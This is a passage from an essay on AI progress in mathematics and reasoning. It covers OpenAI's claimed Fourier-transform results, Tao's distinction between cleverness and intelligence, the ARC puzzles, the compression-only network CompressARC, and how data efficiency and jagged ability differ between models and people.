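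The other half of the proof shows that no circuit can do much better. It uses a measure that combines the rank of a table of numbers, which is roughly how many of its rows are independent of each other, with how many of its entries aren't zero. Any circuit with too few steps could be turned into a table of low rank plus a few extra entries, and the measure shows that the Fourier transform can't be written that way.

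### An idea or a long search?

This looks like an idea because it has the form of a good two-part description, with a rule that covers almost every case and a short list of exceptions. The measure in the second half also comes from a framework that OpenAI used for another old problem, how fast large tables of numbers can be multiplied. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the lower bound for that problem even more shocking than the answer, because he had expected proving it to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP. Using one framework to settle two such problems is close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by doing more with less.

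The result also had a much clumsier predecessor. In the October release, OpenAI had cut the time for the Fourier transform, and for multiplying whole numbers, to

n × (log n)^0.9999999999999

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) states the formula "give or take some 9's". Taken at face value, the formula gives a saving of about three parts in ten trillion for a million digits.

vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, goes through the multiplication algorithm in detail. It arranges the numbers in a box with a prime number of places along each side and performs a small Fourier transform along every side. The usual method handles one side after another. The new algorithm lines up the small transforms so that their basic steps happen at the same time, and the combined steps amount to a large transform of the plus-and-minus kind. A further trick then performs huge batches of those very slightly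 faster, by adding and subtracting partly finished batches so that some of the work counts twice. Two of the components, Rader's and Bluestein's algorithms, are standard. The algorithm is an ingenious combination of parts, but it would be hard to call it a simplification.

Seven weeks later the exponent was one half, with a proof that it can't go lower. People contributed to the progress in between, and Maier notes that OpenAI's paper credits constructions by online contributors. Human mathematics often develops this way too, with a messy first improvement followed by a cleaner argument that shows the right answer.

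It is too early to say whether specialists will find the November proof illuminating. Maier had seen no specialist's review of the mathematics by 1 December. Aaronson has no doubt that the problems "are getting solved", but he wrote on 25 November that it might take years to understand the solutions.

### Cleverness and intelligence

Mathematicians have said more about the earlier results, and they disagree. In December 2025, Terence Tao doubted that genuine artificial general intelligence was within reach of current tools. He thought "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality instead, which he defined as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by "somewhat ad hoc means". Those means might be random, rely on brute force, or come from similar tricks in the training data. He wrote that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much more separate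 in AI tools.

Tao wrote the earlier post before the breakthroughs of 2026. By 11 September 2026, he had joined 24 other Fields medallists in declaring that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao 2026). This doesn't contradict the post, since his definition of cleverness sets no limit on what it can achieve. But that is also a weakness of the distinction, because if no success could count against it, it has to rest on how the models work, and the solutions are only weak evidence of that.

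Roman Sauer's reaction to the October release is the best evidence on the other side. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding the trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative". They carried a method from one subject to another, which Krakauer and colleagues say a calculator can't do.

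By Tao's definition, the same solutions could be examples of cleverness, because the trick was in the training data. But reusing a known trick can't be what separates models from mathematicians, who commonly say that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. Sauer begins by repeating this saying, and he had used his own trick several times. Someone who calls the model merely clever for reusing it would have to say the same of Sauer, unless he and the model recognised in different ways that the trick would work.

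Other results were new but not simple. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The October release included a proof. Aaronson, her husband, quotes her first impressions, including that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a "crazy recursive construction". She could not read the paper without help from AI. She also suspected that there might be another proof, based on a code that mathematicians would find natural. If so, the model missed a shorter proof.

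In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (15 September 2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn complains that AI solutions are often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated" and full of unnecessary complications, though they may contain important new ideas. He adds that human work often goes through a messy stage too, but that people try not to leave it that way. So some of the mess may be there because the companies published before cleaning up the work.

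### Work that solving problems doesn't test

Much of the compression in mathematics happens before anyone proves the theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own research, a theorem about objects called Garside categories. He considers it his second-best result, yet it is "shockingly easy to prove". With the right preliminaries, which are even easier, the proof takes a few pages. The achievement was finding the concepts that made the whole argument short.

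A list of solved problems hardly tests whether models can choose good problems and invent good concepts, because people had already chosen the problems and most of the concepts in them. Nicholas Williams, another of the mathematicians in the Proofs and Prompts collection, points out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures should be. That takes judgement, because nearly all possible problems are worthless. Working out the 10^10^10th digit of π, for example, would be unlikely to reveal anything else (Tao, 2026). The count of 32 out of 100 doesn't measure either ability, though models may have both, and the framework behind the Fourier result suggests that they can invent some good concepts.

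The record also contains little about how the models reached their answers. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the October papers included the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the other 362, readers have only the finished proof. Even a complete transcript would show only what the model wrote down, not whether its internal computation relied on a few general ideas or thousands of narrow ones. The orbit experiments showed that equally accurate predictions can come from very different computations.

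The proofs do show that the models have mathematical ability. The models can't have looked up proofs that didn't exist, and the proofs cost too little to have come from blind search. Whatever the models learned from existing mathematics also works on problems nobody had solved. Sceptics who predicted that accumulated correlations would fail on such problems have to accept either that correlations can be enough or that the models have learned something more.

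### The ARC puzzles

Mathematicians' problems are new, but models still have the advantage of extensive writing about mathematics. François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to remove that advantage too. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed area or to continue a pattern until it hits a wall. The solver has to produce the exact result for a new grid. The puzzles need almost no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should help only a little.

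Language models scored very poorly on the first version of the ARC-AGI test for years. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's limit on computation, and 87.5% with 172 times as much. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder version in March 2025. In trials with members of the public, at least two people solved each of its puzzles within two attempts, and the average participant solved about 60%. The leading models at first scored in the low single digits. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54%, at about $16 per puzzle, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, at about $14.

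The puzzles meant to distinguish intelligence from skill stayed difficult for language models for less than a year after their revision. Practice may explain part of this. Hundreds of ARC puzzles are public, companies can generate many more, and OpenAI trained o3 on some. By Chollet's definition, a score deserves less credit after such practice, but it still deserves some because the test puzzles have their own rules.

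A third version, which opened in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player must discover the goal and the rules by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions this takes with the number people need. The leading models at first scored below 1%. Companies have since replaced all of those models, so these scores may be out of date, as the low first scores on the second version quickly were.

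### A network that only compresses

One entry in the ARC contest directly tests the idea that intelligence is compression. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), Isaac Liao and Albert Gu describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random weights and no earlier training on other puzzles or text. It trains on that one puzzle for about 20 minutes, with the single aim of describing the puzzle's grids in as few bits as possible, and then fills in the missing grid.

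A simple puzzle shows why this can work. Each cell has one of ten colours, which takes about 3.3 bits, so a grid of 10 by 10 cells takes 332 bits. If the second grid in each pair is the mirror image of the first, a network that has learned this rule can save nearly all of the second grid's 332 bits. Minimising the number of bits therefore favours the rule, which also gives the answer for the new grid.

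CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC and about 35% of the easier training puzzles. On the second version it solved about 4%. These scores are low compared with those of the best language models, but remarkable for a system with no prior training. It sometimes found a rule from three examples by compression alone, a step most people would call a small insight.

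Liao and Gu did, however, give the network a good language to compress in. They built it to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured grids alike unless something in the puzzle distinguishes them, and to move information easily along rows and columns. For a network without these features, other descriptions would be short, and it would probably fail. Ebtekar and colleagues found the same dependence on language in the theory.

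CompressARC also comes closer than any language model to what the sceptic recommends. It is tiny, searches for the shortest description, and carries nothing over from one puzzle to the next, so it has to rediscover ideas such as symmetry or counting each time. The models that beat it have stored an enormous amount. Some of that is surely waste, but the comparison suggests that a good stock of earlier ideas helps more with new puzzles than using as few bits as possible.

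### How much text people and models need

The sceptic has a stronger argument, which is that the models first needed far more experience than people do. Researchers usually estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much. Even a mathematician who read 20,000 words a day for 50 years would read only 365 million. The gap hasn't been closing either, since Llama 2 had trained on just 2 trillion tokens a year earlier.

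Counting words somewhat exaggerates how much more data language models need than children do. Children also see, hear and touch things, they can test their guesses by asking a question or knocking over a cup, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. Language models also learn much that no child does, including dozens of languages and most programming languages. But blind children learn to speak from a similar number of words as sighted children, so sight can't be the main reason that people need so few.

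In autumn 2025 Sutskever said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this "a very fundamental thing". Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quotes the remark in *Jagged Intelligence*, her 2026 essay in The Yale Review. The remark is consistent with Sutskever's argument that predicting text well requires understanding the world. A model might have to find the hidden causes of a text to predict it perfectly, and still need far more examples than a person to find them.

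Once trained, a model can learn from much less data. On an ARC puzzle it gets the same three examples as a person, and the best models now solve more of the puzzles in ARC's second version than the average participant did. Models are still far less efficient than people at building general knowledge from nothing, but they have caught up at learning a small new task after training, at least one of this type.

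### Uneven ability

Mitchell writes mainly about how uneven models' abilities are. In people, she says, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones, but a model may solve a hard problem and fail at an easier one that looks much the same. Her best-known example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis. A solver who assumes the number after "but" matters, as it usually does in such exercises, subtracts five and gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse with the extra details.

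The sceptic predicts this kind of mistake, which comes from a correlation in the wording of exercises rather than from what happens to the kiwis. Mitchell gives a clearer example from 2018, a network that classified skin lesions as cancerous or not. It was more likely to classify a lesion as cancerous if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one next to malignant lesions. Neither example shows that the latest models make the same mistakes, because that network was an image classifier and the models in the kiwi study are much older than the ones that solved the problems on djbinder's list.

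More recent evidence suggests that the models' ability remains uneven. In October 2026, the month after he signed the Fields medallists' declaration, Tao still called AI performance "extremely jagged", both within mathematics and outside it (*Math 2.0*, 2026). Most problems at the frontier of mathematics remained unsolved, even with massive computation. The chess results from July 2026 fit this description, since leading models still made illegal moves, although children can play chess without making any.

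Tao's explanation is that mathematics suits the way companies train their models, because a computer can check a proof, the whole subject can be put in digital form, and it has a huge literature to learn from. Models perform much worse where success is a matter of taste, depends on the physical world, or leaves few records. If he is right, models improve mainly where they can practise, and the improvement spreads less to other tasks than it would in a person. That would support Sutskever's remark about generalisation better than any single silly mistake does.

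Models' abilities may also be more uneven than people's because people have to learn with little practice and a limited memory. A person who can prove a deep theorem has had to use the same general abilities for most things, so a good mathematician can usually follow the rules of chess. A model doesn't have to learn within those limits, so it can become superb at one thing and stay poor at a closely related one. It can also become superb at many related things at once. In October 2026, one model produced results across most broad areas of mathematics, usually from a single prompt.
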